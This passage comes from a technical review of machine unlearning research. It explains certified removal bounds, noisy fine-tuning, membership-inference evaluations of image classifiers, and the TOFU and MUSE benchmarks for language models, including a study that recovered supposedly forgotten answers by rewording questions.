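The first term comes from having a finite sample, and remains even if no records are deleted. The second comes from deletion. With a million records, the second term overtakes the first at about 1,000 deletions if ε is small compared with d. Retraining has the same error without the exponential factor, so an approximate method can improve on retraining by at most that factor. In a model with a million weights and ε = 1, the factor is 0.999998.

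The proof that no method can do better is easiest to follow for a model that estimates an average. Suppose most records are zero and a few all equal some vector v, and the people with v ask for deletion. Only zeros remain, whatever v was. The unlearned model must resemble one trained only on zeros, but to be accurate for the original population it should point towards v. It can do both for every possible v only if a model trained on the zeros already had some small chance of pointing in each direction. The number of distinct directions grows exponentially with d, so these chances are too small unless ε is about as large as d.

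Allowing a positive δ doesn't help, which surprised Regehr and colleagues because it often helps in differential privacy. Their result concerns accuracy, so it doesn't rule out methods that match retraining's accuracy with less computation. Their own optimal method still computes the retrained solution for every deletion request. They leave the non-convex case open.

### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

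*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the assumptions of convexity and smoothness with limits on the unlearning procedure.

The crudest certified method shrinks the original weights until their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most some limit C₀, then adds random noise to every weight. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula requires noise with a standard deviation of almost ten times C₀, so the noise added to a single weight is typically larger than the overall length of all the shrunken weights.

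Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many training steps. After shrinking the weights, they fine-tune on the retain set, clipping each gradient to a maximum length C₁ and adding noise at every step. Once they have taken enough noisy steps to meet the target ε and δ, they continue with normal fine-tuning.

The guarantee comes from comparing two runs of the procedure, one starting from the original model and the other from a retrained one. Neither run uses the forget set. Shrinking brings both sets of weights within C₀ of zero, so they start at most 2C₀ apart. Clipping limits how much farther apart each step can push them, and the noise hides part of the gap at each step. Once the two runs are hard to tell apart, further training on the same retained data can't make them easier to tell apart, so the final phase needs no noise.

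For T steps with learning rate r, it is sufficient for the noise added to each weight at every step to have variance

9 ln(1/δ)(C₀ + rC₁T)² / (ε²T).

Using more steps spreads out the noise needed to hide the starting gap, but each step's gradient can add a further difference. The best number of steps is C₀/(rC₁). With C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and r = 0.01, this gives 200 steps, each with noise of standard deviation about 29, compared with 194 for adding all the noise at once. But the noise accumulates, and its standard deviation would reach about 407 if nothing counteracted it. Koloskova and colleagues therefore also describe a version with weight decay, which pulls the weights back towards zero at each step, and they use tighter calculations in practice.

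Koloskova and colleagues tested noisy fine-tuning at ε = 1 on two very small networks, one with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 for CIFAR-10. In each test, a random tenth of the data had to be forgotten. On CIFAR-10, noisy fine-tuning took 10 passes over the data to reach 40% accuracy and 23 to reach 50%, while retraining took 18 and 30. They accept that retraining may still be the best choice when there is enough computing power.

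In another experiment, a small network was trained on top of a ResNet-18 that had already learned from public images, and unlearning was applied only to the small network. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% sooner than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining.

Larger networks do worse under noisy fine-tuning. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied it to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20%, and another 300 steps of normal fine-tuning did not restore it. They attribute the loss to the number of weights. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of that number, while the clipped gradient that should repair the damage stays the same length.

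Dolgova and Stich also argue that any certificate of this kind conflicts with saving time. The proof relies only on the initial shrinking, so it works for any two starting points, including a network with random weights. They show that the chance of missing a given accuracy from a random start is at most e^ε times the chance from the original model, plus 2δ. If noisy fine-tuning at ε = 1 misses its target in 5% of runs from the original model, it misses in at most about 14% of runs from random weights. The same short procedure would then train a new network almost as reliably, so it would be a fast way of retraining.

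This casts doubt on how Koloskova and colleagues explain their speed-ups. They say that accuracy recovers quickly because useful information from the original model survives the noise. If their certificate holds, that information can't make much difference. In one of their CIFAR-10 runs, weight decay halved the weights at each of 30 noisy steps, leaving them at about a billionth of their original values. The noisy phase may instead produce a starting point that trains faster than the one they used for retraining.

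Dolgova and Stich propose two changes. One divides the weights into blocks and adds noise to one block at a time. Each weight gets as much noise per step as before, but the noise disrupts the network less at any one time. The other replaces the worst-case starting gap with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, the unlearned model had 83.4% test accuracy, compared with 86.1% after retraining, and took 51 seconds to produce instead of 46 minutes.

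The second change makes the proof depend on a measurement. To estimate the distance, Dolgova and Stich trained ten pairs of models with matching random seeds, one on the original data and one with the forgotten examples replaced by retained ones, then chose a high value from the results as the limit. Even if all ten distances fall below this limit, the chance that the next pair exceeds it could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, far above the failure rate of one in 100,000 implied by δ. Dolgova and Stich say that the certificate is conditional on the limit being correct, and they show how to recalculate ε for an existing run if the estimate changes. Training the ten pairs also takes far more computation than one retraining, so it is worthwhile only if the developer can reuse the estimate for many deletions.

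### Why the proofs don't reach large language models

Sharding a language model's training data would mean training, say, 20 models on a twentieth of the text each and running all of them to produce every answer. Even then, deletion would take little compute only for text found in a few places. Liu's example of removing Harry Potter involves references scattered throughout the training data, and sixty such passages would affect about 19 of the 20 shards.

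The Newton step fails for language models partly because their loss isn't convex. Developers also stop training well before the gradient reaches zero, so the gradient left after dropping the forget set isn't due to the forget set alone. Finally, the Hessian is far too large to invert, with 10^18 entries for a model with a billion weights.

Noisy fine-tuning doesn't need convexity, but it becomes impractical for large models. At the same noise level per weight, the noise vector for a billion-weight model is about 220 times as long as for the CIFAR-10 network with 20,000 weights. Even in that network, the noise reduced accuracy almost to zero before fine-tuning restored it. Koloskova and colleagues name this problem with size as a limitation of their method. Estimating the distance to a retrained model, as Dolgova and Stich do, would require retraining the language model several times.

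A developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping a pretrained language model fixed and training only a small added component on private data. Sharding could then be exact for the private data, because only the small component would need retraining. The developer could also use the Newton step for a linear component with a convex loss, or noisy fine-tuning for a small network. A proof that covers only the added component would suit a hospital that fine-tunes a public model on its patients' records, but it would not help a novelist whose books were in the pretraining data.

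## Do unlearned image classifiers match retrained ones?

Most unlearning methods for neural networks have no proof that they match retraining, so researchers have to check them by experiment. Image classifiers suit these experiments because they are small enough to retrain hundreds of times, which lets researchers compare unlearned models directly with retrained ones. The match tends to look worse the more closely researchers examine individual images.

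### Accuracy and group-wide tests

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) describes accuracy on the forget set as the simplest measure of forgetting. The aim is to match the retrained model's accuracy on those images, and that accuracy may be high.

An unlearned classifier can easily match a retrained one when the forget set contains mostly ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues use a memorisation score, which is the chance that a model predicts an image's given label after training on it, minus the chance without training on it. If those chances are 98% and 96%, the score is 0.02, and the original model already treats the image almost as a retrained model would, so a method that did nothing would pass a comparison with retraining on a forget set of such images. A mislabelled image might score close to 1, because a model would rarely predict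 the wrong label without having seen it in training. Most of the methods they tested did worse as the images in the forget set became more memorised.

Researchers often add a membership inference test that applies one rule to every image, such as a confidence threshold for separating forgotten images from ones the model never saw. If the rule does no better than guessing, they usually count the unlearning as successful.

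A model can pass both tests while still leaking information about individual images. Suppose a retrained model has 95% confidence in the right answer for an ordinary photo of a dog, and 30% for an unusual one, which it gets wrong. An unlearned model might have 30% for the ordinary photo, because unlearning lowered its confidence too much, and 95% for the unusual one, which it had memorised and unlearning hardly affected. Both models get one of the two photos right and produce the same pair of confidence values. If unseen photos have the same mix of ordinary and unusual images, no confidence threshold can separate them from the forgotten ones. But anyone who knew how models normally respond to each photo would find both of the unlearned model's values suspicious.

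Membership inference scores also have no fixed value that indicates complete unlearning. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) point out in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* that a retrained model need not get the best score. For example, if the forget images are easier to classify than the unseen ones, an attack may do better than guessing even though the model trained on neither.

The evaluators correct for this with a "sample inference game". They divide the data into a retain set, a forget set and an unused test set the same size as the forget set. An adversary receives the unlearned model and images from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set the images came from. The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "forgotten" for forget-set images and for test-set images, averaged over every possible division of the data.

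The adversary's advantage against retraining is exactly zero. Swapping the forget and test sets leaves the retain set unchanged, so retraining produces the same distribution of models. Any bias the adversary has towards particular images therefore cancels out across the original and swapped sets.

Averaging over every division would take too long, so Tu and colleagues average over one division and its swapped version, which is enough to give a retrained model a score of zero. Suppose an attack on a retrained model flags 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The difference is +10 points when A is the forget set and −10 when B is, so the average is zero. Now suppose an unlearning method leaves traces, so that the attack flags 45% of A when A is the forget set and 35% of B when B is, while the rates for unused images stay the same. The differences are +25 and +5, so the average advantage is 15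 points.

The final score is one minus the advantage of the best available attack. When a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training data had to be forgotten, retraining scored 0.993 and the best approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, scored 0.888. The original model scored 0.587 without any unlearning, and Tu and colleagues attribute this high score partly to weak attacks. Measured from 0.587, dampening removed about three quarters of what these attacks could detect, but a better attack might detect more.

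Tu and colleagues also prove that certified removal guarantees a minimum score. With δ = 0, the minimum is 0.90 at ε = 0.1 but only 0.08 at ε = 1.

### A separate test for each image

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) introduced a stronger test, U-LiRA, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. It uses a different decision rule for each image. The evaluators collect confidence values for the image from many models that trained on it and then unlearned it, and from many that never trained on it. They fit a bell curve to each group and check which curve better explains the tested model's confidence. In the example of the two dogs, this would expose both photos.

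The test takes a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They then applied each unlearning method 40 times to each network, each time to unlearn 200 random images from a single class. This gave 10,240 unlearned models per method, half for fitting the curves and half for testing. Each curve used 128 models.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best group-wide attack were both right more than 85% of the time. Two leading unlearning methods, SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, each reduced the group-wide attack's accuracy to below 60%, but U-LiRA's stayed above 70%. SCRUB trains a model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set but match them on the retain set. ℓ1-sparse unlearning fine-tunes the model on the retain set with a penalty that drives many weights towards zero. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods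 similarly, so the group-wide attack, which needs less compute, may still be useful for comparing methods.

Hayes and colleagues attribute the gap to images being unlearned at different rates. SCRUB, for example, stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar unseen images. At that point, the model's confidence is still unusually high on some forget images and already too low on others, and U-LiRA can detect either error. Every method also left some forget images easier to identify than before unlearning.

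Unlearning also reduced the privacy of some retained images. One method combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. It made nearly 70% of the retained images in the affected class easier to identify as training data, possibly because the extra training made the model fit them more closely. A deletion request can therefore reduce the privacy of people who did not make it.

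The U-LiRA attack would be less accurate if an unlearning method produced confidence values that don't follow a bell curve. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, both curves also came from unlearned models, one for forgotten images and one for unseen images. A model reduced to random guessing would therefore pass, because it treats all images alike.

### Looking at the most memorised images

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that even tests of individual images underestimate leakage if researchers choose the images at random, because models memorise most images only slightly. The paper's framework, RULI, uses an ordinary membership inference attack to find strongly memorised images. It puts these in the forget set along with others, then measures how well an attacker can identify the memorised ones. The CIFAR-10 experiments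 used 90 models to estimate how confidence varies for each image.

The main measure is the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies when it wrongly flags 1% of unseen images. Guessing would identify 1%. The attack identified 7% of the images in a random forget set after gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning on the retain set. It identified 22.75% of the memorised images when the forget set mixed them with well-protected ones. For SCRUB, the figures were 3% and 8.5%.

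Accuracy on the forget set did not reflect this difference between the methods. On the mixed forget set, gradient ascent differed from retraining by 7.75 points in accuracy and SCRUB by 7.5, yet the attack identified more than twice as many memorised images after gradient ascent as after SCRUB. The ℓ1-sparse method did best, with 1.9% identified.

Naderloui and colleagues' attack improves on U-LiRA mostly through the choice of images. They ran their own version of U-LiRA against SCRUB, and it identified 1.1% of forgotten images from a single class but 8.6% of memorised ones. Their own attack identified 11.8% of the memorised images. Against the ℓ1-sparse method, U-LiRA did slightly better than their attack, identifying 1.6% compared with 1.4%.

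RULI also tests how closely unlearning resembles retraining. The attacker sees either the unlearned model's output on a forgotten image or the output of a model that never trained on the image. For the second kind of output, RULI uses the original model's output on images left out of its training. This is convenient, but it is an imperfect substitute for a retrained model because the original model trained on other images in the forget set.

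For the ℓ1-sparse method, an attacker trying to tell forgotten images from unseen ones in the unlearned model was right 54.4% of the time, but an attacker comparing the unlearned model with the substitute was right 81.1% of the time. The unlearned model treated forgotten images much like unseen ones, but not as a model without unlearning would.

One reason may be that the method also weakened the model's memory of other images. In a separate comparison, a retrained model correctly classified 96.2% of the memorised images in the retain set. The ℓ1-sparse model correctly classified only 45.1% of them, although its accuracy on test images was just over 2 percentage points lower than the retrained model's. Across four unlearning methods, average accuracy on these retained images was 64.7%.

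### From a test to a lower bound on ε

None of these attack scores is itself an ε, but the error rates of a test can show that ε must be above a certain value. The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition used this to score the entries, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*

The competition used a model that estimates people's ages from photos of their faces. In its scenario, some people in the training data want their photos deleted. Each entry had to remove the influence of those photos in roughly a fifth of the time needed for retraining. The competition attracted 1,121 teams.

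To score an entry, the organisers trained the original model many times with different random seeds and applied the entry's method to each copy. They also retrained many models without the forget set. This gave two lists of confidence values for each forgotten photo, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained models. The organisers searched for the threshold that best separated the two lists. They also tried pairs of thresholds, because some methods produced values that clustered more tightly than those of the retrained models, even if the typical value was similar.

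Suppose the best rule flags 40% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained models. If the method is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from retraining, then

0.40 ≤ e^ε × 0.05 + δ.

With δ = 0, this means that e^ε is at least 8, so ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1.

The 40% and 5% are estimates from a limited number of models. With 100 models of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be 30% and 11%, and we could be confident only that ε is at least about 1. Trying many thresholds on the same models also makes the best one look better than it is, so a strict bound requires testing the chosen threshold on new models.

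We can apply the same calculation to the ℓ1-sparse method, which RULI compares with a substitute for retraining. The attack identified 23.3% of the memorised images at a false-positive rate of 1%. If we accept the substitute in place of retraining and ignore sampling error, ε is at least ln 23.3, or about 3.1.

Such a test can show that unlearned and retrained models differ, but not that they match. If a rule flags 5% of both, the test shows only that ε is at least zero, which is true of every method. A better rule, fine-tuning, or access to the original model might still tell them apart, as in the experiments of Brimhall and colleagues.

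Another problem is that tests can miss rare failures. If an unlearning method returned the original model unchanged once in every thousand runs, a test of 100 runs would miss this about 90% of the time. The competition's estimates also apply to only one training set and one forget set, whereas a certificate usually covers every permitted deletion.

Triantafillou and colleagues combined the estimates for individual photos into a forgetting score. They reduced this score if the unlearned model was less accurate than a retrained one on the retain set or the test set. For example, an entry with 95% of the retrained model's accuracy on the retain set and 90% of it on the test set would keep 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90) of its forgetting score.

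The best entries outperformed existing methods on this measure, and the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable across several versions of the scoring procedure. This is evidence of progress, but a high rank doesn't mean the models were indistinguishable from retrained ones.

### Predicting what retraining would give

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, compare unlearned and retrained models using KLoM (KL divergence of margins). An image's margin compares the model's score for the correct class with its scores for the other classes. KLoM measures how far the distribution of margins from many unlearned models is from the distribution from many retrained ones.

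The KL divergence is the logarithm of how much more likely retraining is than unlearning to produce a given margin, averaged over the retrained models. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If both are bell curves with the same spread, a gap of one standard deviation between their centres gives 0.5, and a gap of two gives 2. If the unlearned models have the same average margin as the retrained ones but half the spread, the divergence is about 0.8.

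Because KLoM is an average, a low value does not rule out rare outcomes that would require a large ε. It is also calculated separately for each image, so it can miss differences in how a model responds to several images together. But a random classifier, which would pass U-LiRA, gets a poor KLoM score because its margins are far from those of a retrained model. Georgiev and colleagues apply KLoM to forgotten, retained and unseen images. They report the 95th percentile for each group because an average can be good despite large errors on a substantial minority of images.

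Their own unlearning method addresses what they call the missing targets problem. Gradient ascent should raise the loss on each forgotten image only to the level it would have in a retrained model. The developer doesn't know that level, and different images reach it after different numbers of steps. If the developer had a retrained model's outputs, they could fine-tune the original model to match them without the risk of raising the loss too far.

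Datamodel matching predicts the retrained model's outputs with data attribution, which estimates how each training example affects a model's predictions. In its simplest form, the predicted margin for an image is a sum of contributions from the training examples. If the contributions total 4 and the forget set accounts for 1.5, the predicted margin after retraining is 2.5. The developer then fine-tunes the original model to match these predictions on the forget set and a sample of the retain set.

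A developer can estimate the contributions by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a regression to their outputs. This takes a lot of computation in advance, so it makes more sense if the developer can reuse the estimates for many requests. Other attribution methods need less computation.

On CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, Georgiev and colleagues found that datamodel matching came closer to retraining than earlier methods for the same amount of computation. Its KLoM scores approached those of full retraining with much less computation. Matching the predicted outputs worked nearly as well as matching the outputs of a real retrained model. The match also extended to images that were not used for fine-tuning. This is more informative than a good KLoM score on the fine-tuning images, which we would expect because the method directly targets the outputs that KLoM measures.

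*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* uses a rougher target that needs no data attribution. For each batch of forgotten images, the developer takes unseen images with the same mixture of classes and averages the original model's predictions on them. Fine-tuning then moves the predictions on the forgotten images towards this average. Every image in the batch has the same target, so the method cannot reproduce how a retrained model's confidence would differ between a picture of an ordinary dog and one of an unusual dog.

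### Errors near the deleted images

Unlearning can also damage predictions on images that nobody asked to delete. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, compared unlearned and retrained models on individual retained and test images. They found that the errors were concentrated on images whose internal representations in the network are similar to those of the deleted images.

They explain the effect with a linear model that forgets one example by gradient ascent. Each step moves the weights in the direction of that example's features, which changes the prediction for another example in proportion to how much their features overlap. The extra squared error, compared with retraining, is therefore roughly proportional to the square of the overlap. If one retained example has an overlap of 0.9 with the deleted one and another has 0.3, the first has about nine times as much extra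 squared error.

Methods that train on random labels for the forgotten images have a similar problem. A model that learns to call a deleted couch a bicycle may also become less sure about other couches. Zhao and colleagues had already found that such methods performed especially badly when forgotten and retained images were close together in the network's representations. Dolgova and Stich show, in a simplified setting, that further training on the retain set can restore the right predictions for the retained examples but not necessarily for new examples near the deleted ones.

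They measured the damage by deleting half of the couch images from CIFAR-100 and applying several unlearning methods to a ResNet-56. Retrained models were 72.1% accurate on all test images, 49.6% on test images of couches, and 99.7% on the couch images that remained in the training set. The table gives the difference from retraining for four of the methods, in percentage points, averaged over five runs.

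| Method | All test images | Test couches | Retained couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence unlearning | −0.6 | −17.6 | −25.0 |
| Gradient ascent | −2.5 | −18.6 | −33.1 |
| Random labels | −4.2 | +0.6 | −11.4 |
| Local teacher distillation | −1.3 | −6.6 | −2.2 |

Influence unlearning, which estimates how removing the data would change the weights, looks almost perfect on the whole test set. But couches are only one of the 100 classes, so even a large loss of accuracy on them hardly affects the total. The retrained models' accuracy on test couches had a standard deviation of about 5 points across runs, so small differences in couch accuracy mean little, but a difference of 17.6 points is too large to attribute to this variation.

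After unlearning with the same method, models still classified 70.6% of the deleted couch images correctly, compared with 47.4% for retrained models. Accuracy was therefore too high on the deleted images, as well as too low on the similar images that were meant to be kept. Gradient ascent produced the same pattern.

Dolgova and Stich try to prevent this with local teacher distillation. They train a small network on the retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then use its predictions on the deleted images as targets for fine-tuning. Since the small network never trained on the deleted images, its predictions on them roughly estimate a retrained model's. The resulting unlearned model classified 53.4% of the deleted couches correctly, compared with 47.4% for retraining. When the small network was trained on randomly chosen retained images instead, the figure was 20%.

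The whole procedure took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining. It depends on finding suitable neighbours, which is easier when the forget set consists of couches than when its images are unrelated.

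## Do unlearned language models match retrained ones?

Large language models, unlike small image classifiers, are usually too expensive to retrain even once. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, add that the original training pipeline and detailed records of the data may be unavailable. Someone who tests an unlearning method on a downloaded open model therefore has no retrained model to compare the result with.

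Benchmarks make retraining practical by testing the removal of fine-tuning data. Researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on material that includes the forget set, and treat the result as the original model. To get the retrained model, they start again from the same pretrained model and fine-tune it on the same material without the forget set. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for pretraining, and if the material was absent from the pretraining data in any form, the retrained model has never been trained on the forget set.

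This substitute does not test the harder case of removing pretraining data. Fine-tuning comes last, so the model learns nothing after the forget set, whereas it learns much more after a document seen early in pretraining. The fine-tuning material is also compact and easy to list, unlike Liu's Harry Potter references. The two models have the same pretraining, so they already behave alike in almost every respect before unlearning starts. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore stronger evidence about data added in fine-tuning than about data from pretraining.

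### TOFU and its p-value

Maini and colleagues introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind, TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), in 2024. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The model learns all 4,000 answers and then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions).

A retrained model usually answers questions about the removed data fluently but wrongly. Lu and colleagues give the example of a question asking which of an author's books shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model named the right book, "Nell: A Tale of Emerald Isle". The retrained model made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". A third model, which had collapsed, repeated the word "keen". Gradient ascent pushes a model towards the third kind of answer. In a retrained model, the probability of the right answer varies widely between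 questions, depending on how much the retain set helps with each one.

TOFU therefore compares probabilities with those of the retrained model. For each question it uses a number called the truth ratio, for which *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) gives the formula:

truth ratio = (average probability of several wrong answers) / (probability of a paraphrase of the right answer).

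Each probability is a geometric average over the answer's tokens, which adjusts for length. If the wrong answers average 0.2 and the paraphrase has 0.5, the ratio is 0.4. A model that has learned the right answer has a low ratio, while one that has to guess should have a ratio closer to 1.

Forty questions give 40 ratios for the unlearned model and 40 for the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each model's ratios that lie below a given value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. If half of one model's ratios lie below 0.6 but only 30% of the other's do, the gap at 0.6 is 0.2. The test's p-value is the probability of getting a largest gap at least that big if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality" and treats anything above 0.05 as indistinguishable from retraining.

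A high p-value means that the test failed to find a difference. This may be because the models are alike or because there were too few questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the p-value when the forget set has n questions and the largest gap is D:

forget quality ≈ 2e^(−nD²).

Suppose an unlearned model still knows a quarter of the answers perfectly and matches the retrained model's ratios on the rest. The largest gap is then 0.25. If the model remembers 10 of 40 answers, forget quality is about 0.16, and it passes comfortably. If it remembers 100 of 400, forget quality is about 0.00000000003. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also notes that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is.

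In experiments with image models, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) found the ordinary two-sample test statistically correct but of little practical use for verifying that a model holds no information about particular examples. It proposes instead to measure the unlearned model's distance from the retrained model relative to its distance from the original. But the new test still assumes that unlearning worked and looks for evidence against it, so a weak test would still pass a bad method. To support a claim of equality, a test has to assume that the models differ by more than some tolerance and find evidence against that.

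Forget quality also pools all the questions, so it can miss errors like those in the example of the two dogs. The score depends on the wording of the reference answer, too. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* compared models using the original answers and then using paraphrases, and forget quality differed considerably. A method could match retraining on the paraphrase while still giving the original sentence far too high a probability.

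Some later studies use TOFU's questions without comparing the unlearned model to a retrained one. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) reports an overall score that combines general performance with memorisation measures, inverted so that more forgetting raises the score. A model can therefore score higher than the retrained one, which is an error under the retraining standard.

### MUSE and its privacy score

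MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), from Shi and colleagues, also provides a retrained model. Three of MUSE's six criteria are whether the unlearned model can still reproduce the text it was meant to forget word for word, whether it can still answer questions about that text, and whether someone can still tell that the text was in its training data.

As Yoon and colleagues describe the benchmark, only the last of these directly compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. The researchers run a membership inference attack on both models and record its AUC, which is the probability that the attack rates a random forgotten passage as more familiar than a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5. The privacy score is the difference between the two AUCs as a percentage of the retrained model's. For example, if the AUC is 0.50 for the retrained model and 0.60 for the unlearned one,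 the AUCs differ by 20%.

The ideal score is therefore zero, and a large positive or negative score is bad. Forgotten passages may still look too familiar to the model, or they may look less familiar than text it has never seen, which also reveals that someone asked for their removal. Using the retrained model's AUC as the baseline avoids the problem Tu and colleagues raised, that forget examples may be easier than unseen ones.

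For the other two criteria, MUSE measures how much of the model's output overlaps with the reference text, and less overlap counts as better. A retrained model sometimes gives a partly correct answer because its training data covers similar things. A model that refuses every question has less overlap, so it scores better on these criteria than the retrained model.

### Near-perfect scores, recoverable answers

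Unlearned models can now get almost perfect scores on TOFU. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, published on 30 November 2026, described a study of whether such models had really lost the information. In the underlying paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion weights, on facts about TOFU's fictional authors and then applied six unlearning methods. (These are not the Gupta and colleagues who worked on adaptive requests.)

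Four of the six methods change the model's weights: NPO, SimNPO, AltPO and RMU. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. AltPO lowers the probability of the forgotten answers and raises that of plausible alternatives. RMU redirects the model's internal representations of the forgotten material. The privacy score in the table is MUSE's, applied to TOFU's data. The last column is explained below.

| Method | Forget quality, 40 questions | Forget quality, 400 questions | Privacy score, 40 questions | Answers recovered, 40 questions |
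|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 29.4 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 4.3 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | −5.4 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | −29.9 | 84.3% |

With only 40 questions, forget quality can take only a few values. NPO scores 0.919 and RMU 0.765, but their largest gaps differ by only one question, at 5 in 40 for NPO and 6 in 40 for RMU. On 400 questions, RMU's score drops to 0.581 even though its largest gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 5.5 (22 questions in 400).

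The remaining two methods add to the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. One of them, which inserts examples with wrong answers, scored a forget quality of 0.405 on 40 questions and 0.006 on 400. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues take this as a sign that the method breaks down as the forget set grows. But the formula puts the gap at about 20 points in the small test and 12 in the large one, so the larger test most likely detected a difference that the smaller one could not.

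By the same reasoning, the best results on 400 questions mean more than those on 40. A forget quality of 0.94 on the larger set requires a gap of less than 4 points, so NPO, SimNPO and AltPO did come close to retraining in this study on the overall distribution of truth ratios. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports much weaker results for existing methods. On the 40-question forget set, only one of its fifteen baseline configurations passed the 0.05 threshold with a three-billion-parameter model, and that model's text had degenerated. The results evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up and tune each method.

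Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues then questioned the four models whose weights had changed. A second language model asked each of the 40 questions in eight ways, and tried again with new wording when an attempt failed. Some of the eight were plain rewordings, and others were meant to talk the tested model out of its usual behaviour. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. The last column of the table gives the average over all eight kinds of question. Rewordings alone recovered about 70% of the answers. SimNPO, with its nearly perfect 0.999, revealed about three quarters of them.

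The paper's comparison figure is 87.5%, for what it calls the unprotected base model. This is presumably the model before unlearning, since an ordinary Llama model would know nothing about invented authors. The paper gives no recovery rate for a retrained model asked the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the 73–84% is due to the forget set.

Some of the recovered answers may not show that the model kept the knowledge. In the paper's main example, the unlearned model correctly says that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a retrained model could guess from the name. The automated judge also made mistakes. When one of the researchers checked ten answers by hand, they agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the others, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a recovery. One of these said the author's father was an architect and his mother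 a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. Retrained models also produce plausible wrong answers, so their recovery rate would probably be well above zero.

Some information certainly survived. One of the ten answers, from the NPO model, reproduced almost exactly a long sentence from the training data about how an author's parents had influenced his writing, and nobody could guess that wording. The retrained model would have shown how common such cases are compared with lucky guesses. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that such tests often supply information to the model themselves, which makes it hard to know where an answer came from. Asking a retrained model the same questions would help with that problem too.

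The researchers also translated the original questions into seven other languages, and about 3% of the answers counted as leaks. They used a different measure for the translated questions, based on overlapping words, and caution against comparing the two rates directly.

### Invented facts and a matched retrained model

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) ran every test they used on unlearned models on a retrained model too. Their study is a July 2026 preprint and uses small models, the largest with 1.7 billion weights.

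The experiment used nine pretrained models from five families, with five random seeds for each, giving 45 combinations, or cells. In each cell, the model learned four facts to be unlearned later and four to be kept, mixed in with ordinary text. All eight were made-up statements about made-up names, each in three phrasings. The retrained model went through the same training sequence without the four facts to be unlearned.

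A fair test needs the facts to keep, because without them a developer could unlearn perfectly by going back to the pretrained model. Here, going back would also lose the facts the model should retain. The study measures error, in nats, as the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives the right answer, so an error one nat lower means a probability about 2.7 times as high. On the facts to keep, the pretrained model had an error of 6.6 nats and the retrained model 2.4.

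Yang and Yeung produced 820 unlearned models across the cells, using gradient ascent, NPO, task-vector subtraction and two methods that try to return the model to its earlier state on the forget facts only. They first judged the unlearned models by how closely their predictions matched the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training, which they describe as the field's usual way.

Candidates that passed this check still retained the facts. Yang and Yeung tested them with phrasings used in neither the original training nor the unlearning, and compared the forget facts with 16 similar facts that no model had seen. If a candidate had forgotten, its error should have changed from the pretrained model's by about the same amount on both groups. Instead, its error on the forget facts was on average 2.82 nats below the never-learned level (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which means the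 candidates gave the right answers about 17 times as much probability as they should have.

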